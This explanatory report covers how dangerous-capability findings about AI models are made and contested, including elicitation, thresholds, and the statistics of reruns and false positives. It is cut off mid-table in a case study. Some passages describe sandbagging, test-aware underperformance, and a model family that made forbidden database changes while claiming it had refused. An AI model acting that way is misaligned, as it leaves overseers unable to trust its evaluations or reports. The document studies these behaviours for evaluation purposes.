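# Contesting AI capability findings: why retests can overturn a finding of absence more easily than a finding of presence

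## What a capability finding claims, and why the two kinds are contested differently

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Developers and governments care most about tests for dangerous capabilities, which are meant to show whether a model could help someone do things like break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Ethics and cost often rule out testing the dangerous task itself, such as having an amateur try to grow a pathogen with the model's help, so evaluators set proxy tasks and judge the danger from the results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists the usual forms: multiple-choice questions, open questions that a human marks, tasks that the model attempts as an agent with software tools, and trials of how far people get on a difficult task with the model's help.

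*Capability* here means what a model can do under stated conditions, whether or not it does it by default. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has the capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Most of the difficulty is in establishing that a model has tried, because an unmodified model may refuse the task, misread the answer format, or stop after one attempt at something it would have solved on the fifth. Evaluators call the work of overcoming these problems *elicitation*. They rewrite prompts, connect tools, allow more computing at run time, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen examples). Much of the work goes into the *harness* (or scaffold), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

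An *elicitation procedure* is one fully specified way of doing all this, including the model version, prompts, harness, fine-tuning, budget and number of attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, describes a capability claim that omits the procedure as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### Thresholds and what follows from crossing them

A *capability threshold* is a level of capability at which a law or company policy requires added safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for each kind of danger the company tracks. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach "High" is to be able to automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs security controls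 and safeguards against misuse before release, while a Critical one needs safeguards during development. OpenAI committed in that version to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards.

The score does not trigger any of this by itself. OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", and an internal committee weighs the results with other evidence and recommends a decision. A finding is therefore a judgement, which others can dispute.

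In this report, a *positive finding* is the conclusion that a model has the capability at the threshold level, and a *negative finding* is the conclusion that it does not. Companies sometimes reach neither. In its statement of 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. The company was admitting that it could not support a negative finding, which is much weaker than claiming a positive one.

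Thresholds also have a legal setting in the European Union. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Signing it is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards its safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test. Signatories choose their own risk tiers and evaluate their models against them. The Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they include the power to demand access to a model and to recall it.

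### Who tests, and what each party stands to gain

Developers test their own models before release. Those that sign the Code also commit to using independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already accepted as safe or they search properly and find nobody qualified. Government bodies also run evaluations, as do researchers who write benchmarks and publish scores on them.

Whether a developer wants a high score depends on the test. On ordinary benchmarks for coding or mathematics it does, because customers and investors read the leaderboards, and it will pay engineers to tune the prompts and harness until the scores stop rising. On a test for dangerous capabilities, a high score can lead to restricted access, a late launch or a halt. This difference matters even if nobody cheats, because a team may spend six weeks on the harness for a benchmark and two days on the harness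 for a dangerous-capability test. Developers also have some reasons to test dangerous capabilities thoroughly, since network defenders will pay for a model that is good at finding flaws, and a developer whose supposedly harmless model is used in an attack will regret having tested it lightly.

Competition makes the problem worse. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) warn that a race between companies could discourage strong methods where evaluation is voluntary. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) expect strong economic and political incentives for quick, incomplete fixes after a positive test, along with pressure to argue that the science of evaluation is too young to justify a slowdown.

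A regulator gains grounds for action from a high result and looks bad if somebody else finds a danger it missed, so it has reason to try hard to elicit capabilities. It also has to defend its finding against a well-funded opponent, and a *false positive*, a positive finding about a model that lacks the capability, would damage its credibility in the next dispute. Independent evaluators make their names by finding what the developer missed, yet they often need the developer's permission to test at all, and a harsh report may lose them access to the next model. The Code defines "independent external" by the absence of financial, operational and management dependence on the developer, but dependence on the developer for access is harder to rule out by definition. Benchmark authors have a smaller stake, but they like a test that leaves room for higher scores, and a low first score helps show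 that the test is difficult. They have little reason to spend months on a harness that would raise that score.

These are inferences from each party's position, not measurements. They suggest looking for thin elicitation first in a developer's negative findings and in the baseline scores that come with a new benchmark.

### "At least one" against "none"

The two kinds of finding differ in logical form. Let A be the set of *admissible* elicitation procedures, meaning those that count for the purpose at hand. Let s(e) be the score the model would average over many runs of procedure e, and let T be the threshold score.

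- Positive finding: s(e) ≥ T for at least one e in A.
- Negative finding: s(e) < T for every e in A.

Put differently, both are claims about the largest value of s(e) over the whole set, and nobody ever gets to try the whole set.

Suppose a developer tries twelve procedures, out of possibly thousands, and its model falls short of the threshold under all of them. A thirteenth procedure that reaches the threshold would refute the negative finding, no matter who finds it. Now suppose a regulator reports one procedure that reached the threshold, and the developer replies with its twelve failures. Those failures are consistent with the regulator's finding, because the regulator never claimed that those twelve procedures would work.

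The natural way to contest a negative finding is therefore a *stronger retest*, which uses better elicitation than the original evaluation did. A stronger retest is much less useful against a positive finding. Success confirms the finding, while failure means either that the retest was not really stronger for this model and task or that something was wrong with the original success. The only way to tell which is to go back to the original with a *same-procedure rerun*, which repeats the original elicitation procedure, preferably on fresh tasks. It directly tests the one procedure that the positive finding rests on. How much it proves depends on chance and on the number of tasks, because a single run only estimates s(e).

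How easily a retest can overturn a finding depends on whether the finding is negative or positive, not on who made it. In most important disputes, the developer will be defending a negative finding and the regulator a positive one. But if a regulator finds that a model is below a capability threshold and the developer's own staff later get it to perform above that threshold, their result overturns the regulator's finding just as it would overturn a developer's.

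### Lower bounds, and the exception for misuse

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the standard statement of the argument. They write that when a model completes a task, it can do at least that much, so evaluations establish a lower bound on capability. They see no comparable way to establish an upper bound, because no principled method exists for telling whether an evaluator has elicited a model's best performance. More fine-tuning or a better harness may let a model succeed where it failed before, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo on a hacking benchmark. They also worry about in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task looks safe, but it might still acquire the missing skills while attempting the task.

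Hardly anyone now disputes that a test can miss a capability a model has. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls this a commonplace, and OpenAI's framework treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It is still an open question whether better methods will fix the problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says current tests are "not yet sufficient" to rule out a given harmful capability, which leaves open the possibility that better tests could. Barnett and Thiergart think the limit will remain for as long as evaluators infer capability from observed behaviour.

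Mahran's own result supports the pessimists on *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation by the model or by its developer's design. He describes the evaluator and the model by which inputs each can tell apart. A model that can tell apart all the inputs its evaluator can is able to ignore some of the differences and answer exactly as a weaker model would. The evaluator then cannot detect the sandbagging from the model's answers, however much it tests. A weaker model cannot imitate a stronger one this way, because it cannot act on a difference it does not detect. The proof covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a task but not sufficient. It also assumes a perfect imitation by a model that knows which inputs its evaluator can tell apart, and it does not settle whether any existing model could manage this.

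A failed test still has some value as evidence. Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, and they count failure on well-chosen proxy tasks as evidence for it. Barnett and Thiergart reply, in effect, that a failure is not strong evidence on its own. The two positions are fairly close, because the strength of the evidence depends on the effort put into the test. Failure after months of skilled work with fine-tuning access is better evidence of inability than failure after an afternoon of prompting. Readers can't judge that effort if a report says only that the model failed.

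Barnett and Thiergart also allow one exception, for misuse, which shrinks the set A. If the only worry is what human attackers could get out of a model, procedures beyond the attackers' reach do not matter, so evaluators who can outdo the attackers have in effect covered the set. To outdo them, evaluators need advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or the right to fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. They also need to keep those advantages, which they mostly lose if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) or a thief takes them.

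The exception is narrow. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a state with large budgets and specialists. They will struggle even to estimate what such a state can do, because that information is classified. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that evaluations at the time missed important routes of attack or under-elicited the models. The exception also does not cover a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, since it might use abilities that no human evaluator brought out.

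Developers and regulators have nonetheless built their standards around it. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available harness, aiming to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract. Signatories of the Code must at least "match" the elicitation capabilities of the relevant misusers, and must also match how people are expected to use the model. This is weaker than Barnett and Thiergart's demand that evaluators be better than the attackers. Shah and colleagues consider asking evaluators to put in more effort than an attacker would, but call this probably too conservative and leave the right amount open.

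### Why a split chemical sample is a poor model

In food or drug testing, two sides can settle a dispute by splitting a sample between the regulator's laboratory and the manufacturer's. Both laboratories measure the same quantity, such as milligrams of lead per kilogram, and either can err in either direction. This fits the formula of classical test theory, an early twentieth-century account of test scores, in which the observed score is a true score plus a random error that averages out to zero. If the two laboratories are equally good, the second reading counts against the first just as much whether it is lower or higher.

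Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that most AI evaluations tacitly assume this formula when they report average accuracy, and that it does not hold for AI systems. The phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the system prompt all shift scores systematically, so Jo and Wilson add a term to the formula for each. Repeating the same test does not average out these shifts. Weak elicitation also shifts scores systematically, mostly downward, because a poor harness hides ability the system has. A good harness is much less likely to make a system appear to have ability it lacks.

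Copies of a model's weights are identical, whereas two halves of a chemical sample can differ or decay. So if both sides test the same version of a model and get different results, the difference comes from the procedure or from chance. They do have to check the version, because one model may exist in many versions with different fine-tuning, tools and safeguards, as the Code's glossary notes. The chemist's reasoning, in which errors can run in either direction, applies only when both sides also use the same procedure.

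### What counts as admissible, and what counts as a success

The scheme of "at least one" against "none" depends on two things that it does not supply.

The first is a definition of "admissible". If the definition is too loose, positive findings are too easy to produce. An evaluator could fine-tune a model on the answers to the test, allow so many guesses that one of them is right, or have a human expert do the hard part. If the definition is too strict, a developer can dismiss any success as something no real attacker would attempt. The Code's two tests, matching the misusers and matching the expected use, are the beginnings of a standard, but someone still has to specify who the misusers are and what they can do, and developers do not always do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 50 per cent on this point because the developer had listed its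 elicitation methods without connecting them to the efforts of likely attackers. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has called for shared elicitation practices across the field, which would at least give both sides a common basis for argument.

The second is some assurance that a recorded success is real. Bova and colleagues explicitly make a common simplifying assumption, that a test for a level of danger above the model's true one always fails. They estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test detects, so under this assumption every error is an underestimate and no positive finding is false. But real tests can record false successes. The test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the model may guess or find a shortcut to the right answer that doesn't require the skill in question. Even a genuine success on a proxy task may not carry over to the real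 task. Barnett and Thiergart, though confident that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability, grant that evaluations rest on the assumption that such successes carry over. A developer can therefore contest a positive finding, but it needs the record of the successful runs to do so, however many failed runs of its own it can show.

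## How much a success, a failure and a rerun each prove

The contrast between "at least one" and "none" assumes known success rates, but in a real dispute each side can only estimate them from perhaps a few dozen runs. Evaluators usually have models choose words with some randomness, so the same model with the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. How much a result proves therefore depends on the number of runs as well as the procedure.

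Let p(e) be the chance that one run of procedure e succeeds. This is the previous section's s(e) for tests in which each run either passes or fails. If T is the success rate at the threshold, a positive finding needs at least one admissible procedure with p(e) ≥ T, and a negative finding needs p(e) < T for every admissible procedure.

The threshold T can be low. A model that succeeds one time in fifty may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying and can tell a working exploit from a broken one. T would be much higher for dependable unsupervised work.

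### What zero successes rule out

Suppose evaluators run a procedure n times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the highest rate at which n straight failures would still happen at least 5% of the time:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all ten attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 26%, so a developer that reports ten failures and no successes has not excluded a success rate of one in four. Sixty failures lower the limit to 4.9%, and 299 lower it to 1%. For a large number of failures, n, the limit is approximately 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal.

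The limit applies only to the procedure that failed. Sixty failures with a bare prompt put a ceiling of 4.9% on the bare prompt's success rate, but no ceiling on the same model's rate in a harness with tools and retries. The difference between procedures can be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. A developer who argues from "0 of 60" to "the model cannot do this" takes two steps. The first is from the sixty runs to p(e), which the formula covers. The second is from p(e) to every other admissible procedure, which requires a judgement about how good e was, and more runs of e do not help with that judgement.

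The formula also assumes that runs are independent. Evaluators often violate this by trying a few tasks many times each, or by writing hundreds of prompts from a dozen templates. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so a repeat adds less evidence than a new task would. Kaur uses the standard correction from survey sampling, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, a benchmark's effective size is about 29% of its nominal size.

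Suppose an evaluation has six tasks, and all ten attempts at each fail. A correlation of 0.21 between repeated runs would reduce the sixty runs to about twenty-one independent ones and raise the upper limit from 4.9% to about 13%, though Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula is only a rough guide. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured a correlation of about 0.21 in repeated runs of AI agents across 100 pairs of model and task.

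Readers often can't work out the limit for themselves. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures on frontier models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. None included a measure of how much the trials depended on one another.

### Designing a test for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats a claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold p₀ in advance and starts by assuming that the true success rate is at least that high. The evaluator may conclude that the capability is absent, meaning that the true rate is below p₀, only after seeing so few successes that a rate of p₀ would rarely produce that few.

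If p₀ is 5%, for example, an evaluator that allows no successes needs 59 failures in a row, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. But if the true rate is 1%, safely below the threshold, the model has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 runs without a success, so the evaluator will fail to establish a correct negative finding almost half the time. If the evaluator plans 93 runs and tolerates one success, the risk of wrongly declaring absence is still 5%, but the chance of correctly declaring it, called the test's *power*, rises to about 76%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact power curves and apply them to published evaluation data. They conclude that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

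An evaluator that tests five capabilities, each at the 5% level, has up to a 25% chance of wrongly clearing at least one, so testing many capabilities at once needs a correction. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that the paper covers, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. In the example with p₀ at 5%, this raises the required run of failures for each capability from 59 to 90.

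Evaluators can use fewer trials by checking results as they arrive. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt the sequential probability ratio test, in which the evaluator updates the evidence after each run and stops once it crosses a preset limit. They report that this cuts the average number of trials by up to 40% for a model that lacks the capability, without weakening the guarantees. The limit has to account for the repeated checks. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out that an analyst who keeps checking an ordinary p-value and can stop at any time is certain to reach "significance" eventually, even when there is nothing to find. They instead treat an audit as a series of bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the auditor's stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value, however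 the auditor chooses each case and decides when to stop.

Zhou and colleagues also ask when passing an audit would show that no failure exists anywhere. They study kinds of input on which a system performs badly, but the same logic applies to capability findings. A pass applies only to the strategy the auditor used. They prove that, as the auditor's budget grows, a pass comes to mean that no failure exists, provided the strategy is guaranteed to converge on a failure whenever there is one.

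Such strategies exist for inputs drawn from a known population. Elicitation procedures have no known population, because they include harnesses and fine-tuning methods that nobody has invented yet. Barnett and Thiergart raise this difficulty about upper bounds. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, also at ICML, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski consider the tasks instead. They characterise when a finite set of tests can certify a capability across several environments at once, and find that the number of samples needed depends on a measure of how far the environments differ. Their result also requires a specified family of environments.

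### When a developer's rerun counts against a regulator

A developer can use failed tests to support its own finding that a capability is absent or to contest a regulator's finding that one is present. In the second case, the main question is which procedure failed.

Suppose a regulator reports that its procedure succeeds 60% of the time, but the developer runs the exact procedure ten times and fails every time. If the regulator's figure were right, the chance of this would be 0.4^10, or about 0.0001, so something is wrong with the regulator's result. The regulator may have used a different model version, leaked an answer, or had a person help at a critical moment. If the regulator had instead claimed a success rate of 10%, ten straight failures would have a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and the regulator could reasonably dismiss them.

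The number of failures that a same-procedure rerun needs depends on the success rate the regulator claimed. If the claimed rate is 60%, the probability of four straight failures is below 5%. Getting below 5% takes 29 straight failures if the claimed rate is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%. A report that says only that "the model succeeded" is much harder to refute than one that gives a rate, which is a good reason to require regulators to give one.

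These figures treat the regulator's 60% as exact, but it may come from only ten runs. Six successes in ten are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as low as 30%. A better calculation uses both sets of runs. If six successes were scattered at random over twenty runs, the chance that all six would fall in the regulator's ten is about 0.5%, so the developer still has a strong case that the two sides were not testing the same thing. If the regulator had one success in ten runs and the developer had none in ten, the chance of the success falling on the regulator's side would be 50%, so that rerun would show nothing.

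A developer may also refute the rate without refuting the finding. Ten failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. If the threshold is 10%, the developer has shown that the regulator overstated the rate, but not that the model is below the threshold.

Khurdi's experiments indicate how often a real result fails to reappear. He gave nine models tasks in simulated business software and compared the database before and after each run, looking for irreversible changes that the task did not authorise. Among 13 pairs of model and task that produced such damage at least once, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time. In a later set of five pairs the figure was 57.5%, but Khurdi reports that this sample was too small to count as confirmation. No pair produced damage on every run. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model he tested, did damage on one task, in 5 of 32 runs, so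 a single repeat of that task would have an 84% chance of showing no damage. Khurdi measured harmful mistakes rather than dangerous capabilities, but the chance that a rerun misses a real result is calculated the same way for both.

A rerun has to copy the scoring as well as the prompts and tools. In Khurdi's study, one family of models made a forbidden change while stating that it had refused. A grader working from the transcript would have scored those runs as safe refusals, but a comparison of the database scored them as damage. Two parties using the same harness could therefore disagree on every such run if one graded the transcript and the other compared the database.

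Suppose the developer ignores the regulator's procedure and uses a weaker one. In this example, also with invented figures, the weaker procedure succeeds 1% of the time on a model that has the capability and never on a model that lacks it. Ten straight failures would then have a 90% chance of occurring if the model has the capability and a 100% chance if it doesn't. They hardly distinguish the two cases, whether the regulator's own procedure works 60% or 10% of the time. A thousand straight failures would be strong evidence of absence, because a capable model would produce them only about 0.004% of the time. But the developer would have to show that its procedure does succeed 1% of the time on capable models, because if it never works on them, no number of failures is evidence of absence.

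### When a clean result outweighs one observed harm

Kaur puts these comparisons on a common scale, and her results are less one-sided than the argument so far. She writes about red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful outputs from a model, and she objects to the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Her "harm" corresponds to a success in a test of a dangerous capability.

Her measure is the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of a result if the model poses an elevated risk, divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 is no evidence at all. Let the harm rate be p under elevated risk and rp under acceptable risk. Kaur mostly takes r = 0.5, since she regards a halving as the improvement that safety reports most often claim. For n independent trials without any harm, the likelihood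 ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

With p = 0.1% and 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, this comes to 0.77. Someone who started at even odds would lower their probability of elevated risk only to about 44%.

Solving for n gives the number of trials that a clean result needs in order to reduce the odds to a chosen fraction τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)], which is about −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

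When p is 1%, halving the odds takes 138 trials, and cutting them to a tenth takes 458. When p is 0.1%, the same reductions take 1,386 and 4,602. Each tenfold fall in the harm rate requires about ten times as many trials. Kaur derives τ from how bad each kind of error is. A regulator that starts from even odds, and regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, needs τ = 0.01. Reaching that takes 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1%, which is feasible, but 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%.

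Her two theorems follow from this formula. For a given limit on the number of trials, some benchmark within that limit can provide the required evidence of safety if the harm rate is above a certain threshold, but none can if it is below. With a limit of 100,000 trials and a requirement only to halve the odds, that threshold is about one harm in 72,000 trials. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is that rare, but she argues that where one might be, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

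The comparison with an observed harm comes next. If exactly one of n trials produces a harm, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^(n − 1)

The 1/r counts towards elevated risk, because a given harm is twice as likely if the rate is twice as high. The rest of the formula counts towards acceptable risk, because the other n − 1 trials were clean. A clean result and a single harm carry equal weight at the *crossing rate*, approximately ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]. For 520 trials and a halved rate, this is about 0.00133, or one harm in 750 trials. The clean result is stronger evidence than the single harm above that rate and weaker below it. The table applies Kaur's formulas to 520 trials.

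| Harm rate if risk is elevated | Odds of elevated risk after no harms, multiplied by | Odds of elevated risk after one harm, multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.267% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.133% (crossing rate) | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

At a harm rate of 1%, a clean result and a single harm both favour safety, though Kaur reports that the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. The elevated-risk hypothesis predicts about five harms in 520 trials at that rate, so seeing only one is reassuring. Kaur notes that one harm is no evidence either way at twice the crossing rate, and that it supports the safer hypothesis at higher rates. A clean result outweighs a harm that points towards danger only at harm rates between 0.133% and 0.267%.

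The crossing rate is an exception to the idea that failing to find something proves little, but only for questions about how often a model does something. Under both of Kaur's hypotheses, the model can produce the harm, and they differ over how often it does. That is the right question for a common harm under ordinary prompting, and a clean benchmark of modest size is enough to answer it well. Disputes over dangerous capabilities are more often about whether a model can do something at all when a skilled person tries to make it.

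### Reproduced successes and discriminating procedures

Kaur separately compares the hypothesis that the model can produce the output under some elicitation procedure with the hypothesis that it cannot do so under any. If ε is the procedure's false-positive probability, meaning the chance that it yields an apparent success on a model that lacks the capability, then a reproduced success has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε. At an ε of 2%, the ratio is 50, enough to turn odds of ten to one against the capability into five to one in favour. A null result has a ratio close to 1, however many trials were run, because a capable model would also produce nothing most of the time if successes are rare. Kaur warns against dividing 1/ε by the ratio for a benchmark result to show how much better positive evidence is, because the two ratios compare different pairs of hypotheses.

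The figure of 1/ε assumes that the procedure always works on a capable model. If it works 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.6/ε, or 30 in the example. Somebody also has to establish ε, most naturally by running the procedure on models known to lack the capability and counting the apparent successes. If there are none, the limit for zero events applies here too. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a proposal for claims based on automated evaluation, reports no false signals among 20 components with no real effect, and gives the upper limit on the false-positive rate as 13.9%. With a limit that high, a regulator can claim a likelihood ratio of about 7, not 50, for a procedure that always works on capable models. Bringing the limit below 2% would take 149 clean control runs, and even then the limit would hold only for models and tasks like those in the control.

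Kaur then extends her formula for clean results from fixed benchmarks to any elicitation procedure. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure elicits the harm from a model with elevated risk, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. After n independent failures the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n, so the evidence comes from the gap between the two rates, which Kaur calls *discrimination*. In her illustrative figures, a single failed campaign with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 shifts the odds by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark on which elevated risk means a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 prompts to match it. If q₀ is instead 0.85, with q₁ still 0.9, five failed campaigns together provide less evidence than that single failure.

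How much a success proves also depends on the gap between the procedure's success rate on models that have the capability and its rate on models that lack it. If those rates are 0.9 and 0.1, a success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by nine. If they are 0.9 and 0.85, it multiplies the odds by only 1.06, even though the success rate on capable models is the same. A high attack success rate is therefore a poor guide to a procedure's value. If a red team can get "dangerous" material out of every model, including models that everyone agrees are harmless, its grader is probably too generous or its standard of danger too low.

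Kaur's claim that a null result proves nearly nothing depends on successes being rare. If a developer can show that its procedure nearly always elicits the capability from models that have it, a failure on the new model is real evidence of absence. To show this, the developer must run the same procedure on a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result, and without it nobody can weigh a null result. A positive control can still mislead if the new model recognises tests and underperforms on them while the reference model does not. In that case, q₁ from the reference model is too high, and the failure is weaker evidence of absence than the formula gives.

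Adaptive testing also changes what counts as one trial. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each in response to the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again from the beginning with another person or a fresh random seed. Kaur expects the main misuse of her framework to be counting a hundred adaptive prompts as a hundred trials. Her theorems also assume that trials are independent, and she says an adaptive method would overturn them if the testing it required grew more slowly than one over the harm rate.

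### How repeated elicitation produces false positives

A regulator is right to try many procedures, since a positive finding needs only one that works. But reporting the best score from that search is risky, because that score usually reflects luck as well as a good procedure.

In an illustrative case, a regulator tries twenty equally good harnesses, each on its own sample of 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 40% under every harness. Chance gives the scores a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the expected best score is near 53%. If the threshold is 50%, any one harness has about a 10% chance of reaching it by luck, but there is an 87% chance that at least one of the twenty will. The regulator would then announce a positive finding about a model whose true success rate is ten points below the threshold under all twenty harnesses. A developer that chose the lowest of the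 twenty scores would report about 27%. Trying every harness on the same 50 tasks would narrow the gaps between the scores, though an easy set of tasks could then raise them all together.

Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small set of test items, and then checked the instructions on 600 items not used in the selection. With 16 selection items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than on the held-out items. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Most rewrites after the first were in fact harmful.

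Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and some companies could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates by simulation that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points. It also reports an experiment on the real leaderboard in which submitting several variants gave an advantage even when the underlying models were identical.

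Harnesses can have the same problem, since engineers and automatic optimisers improve them by trying changes and keeping what scores well. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues showing that this overfits when the search and the final report use the same benchmark. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) adds, from Wang and colleagues, that evolving a harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1 gained little on held-out tasks and did not beat running the agent more times on the same budget. Evolving a harness did beat a search baseline on long-horizon games, so some of the gains from elicitation are real and some are luck, and the selection score can't distinguish the two.

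False positives also accumulate across campaigns. If each of ten independent campaigns has a 2% chance of producing one, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. With fifty campaigns it is 64%. These figures are again only illustrations, but because false positives accumulate, a reader of a positive finding needs to know how many attempts came before it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from a network of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that elicitation can overfit as well as underestimate capability. It asks evaluators to document each round of changes, the reason for it and its effect on the results. AISI has its researchers report negative results alongside positive ones, though its stated aims are to avoid duplicated work and refine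 a shared approach.

The remedy is for the regulator to set some tasks aside before the search begins, fix every detail of the winning procedure, and then report its score on those tasks. In the example with twenty harnesses, a winner with a true rate of 40% has about a 10% chance of reaching 50% on another 50 tasks, and about a 0.3% chance on 200. A harness with a true rate of 55% would pass the larger test more than 90% of the time. The fresh set has to be reasonably large. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gains but left single estimates off by about 6 points. For the ten campaigns, if each apparent success also had to pass a confirmation test with an independent 2% false-positive rate, the overall chance of a false positive would fall from 18% to about 0.4%.

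That last figure depends on the errors being independent, and some are not. New tasks remove the effects of a lucky draw and of leaked answers to the old tasks. But a grader that accepts wrong answers will accept them on the new tasks too, and a shortcut that avoids the dangerous skill may work just as well the second time. To find such errors, somebody has to read the transcripts of the successful runs.

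## Same model, different harness: GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-6 Astra

Most of the success rates in the worked examples so far were invented. In two real cases, testers ran the same model in a different harness, and the score changed by far more than chance could explain.

### GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's hacking tasks

In April 2024 Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a suite of security tests for language models. One part checks whether a model can exploit flaws in small programs. Software generates most of the programs at random and stores a working solution for each, so these tasks are solvable and a model can't have memorised them. One category covers buffer overflows, in which input spills past the memory reserved for it. A model scores 1.0 for a full exploit and 0.5 for getting part of the way.

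OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on the buffer-overflow tasks, and most other models scored zero. Based on the results across all categories, Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence "in their present states". They set no capability threshold, but their conclusion is close to a negative finding.

Later writers often treat the 5% as the share of tasks solved. Barnett and Thiergart, for instance, write that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities. Because of the half marks, the model may have fully exploited fewer than 5%, and possibly none.

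Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's Project Zero, which hunts for software flaws, argued that Meta had made the tasks unrealistically difficult. Meta's prompt contained a program's whole source file and required the model to give only the answer, in a fixed format. The model could not write out its reasoning or run the program. Google's harness, Project Naptime, let a model form a guess, test it and revise it, as human researchers do. It gave the model room to reason, a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, and it automatically checked whether an answer worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. The testers allowed one, ten or twenty separate attempts per task and counted the best.

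Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's original prompt with the same numbers of attempts. The table gives the average scores they reported on the buffer-overflow tasks.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
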